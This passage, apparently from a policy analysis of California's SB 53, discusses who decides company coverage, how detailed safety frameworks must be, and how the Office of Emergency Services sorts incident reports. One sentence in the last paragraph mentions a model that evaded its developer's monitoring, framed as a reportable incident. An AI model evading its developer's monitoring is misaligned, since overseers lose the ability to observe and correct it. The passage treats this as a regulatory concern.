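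Singer and colleagues expect three early choices to shape the system for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. SB 53 divides the power to make these choices unevenly.

Only the legislature can change which companies the law covers. In its yearly recommendations, the Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

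No agency has clear authority over how detailed a framework must be. The Office of Emergency Services can write rules, but the act mentions only rules on incident reporting. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a company fails to publish a "compliant" document, so he could sue over a framework too thin to describe the company's approach to one of the ten topics. A judge would then have to say how much description is enough. Until a court rules, the companies decide. More detail would let a biologist check Pelican's factor of two, but it might also help attackers find weak points in the filters. Pelican already has a legal reason to avoid precise promises, so a framework written without outside pressure will probably be thinner than the public would want.

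The Office of Emergency Services controls how incident reports are handled. It has to distinguish a model that briefly misbehaved in a test from one that evaded its developer's monitoring, and the companies choose what to report. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want stronger evaluation of models and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. Such AI can make a framework outdated very quickly, but SB 53 requires a company to review its framework only once a year.
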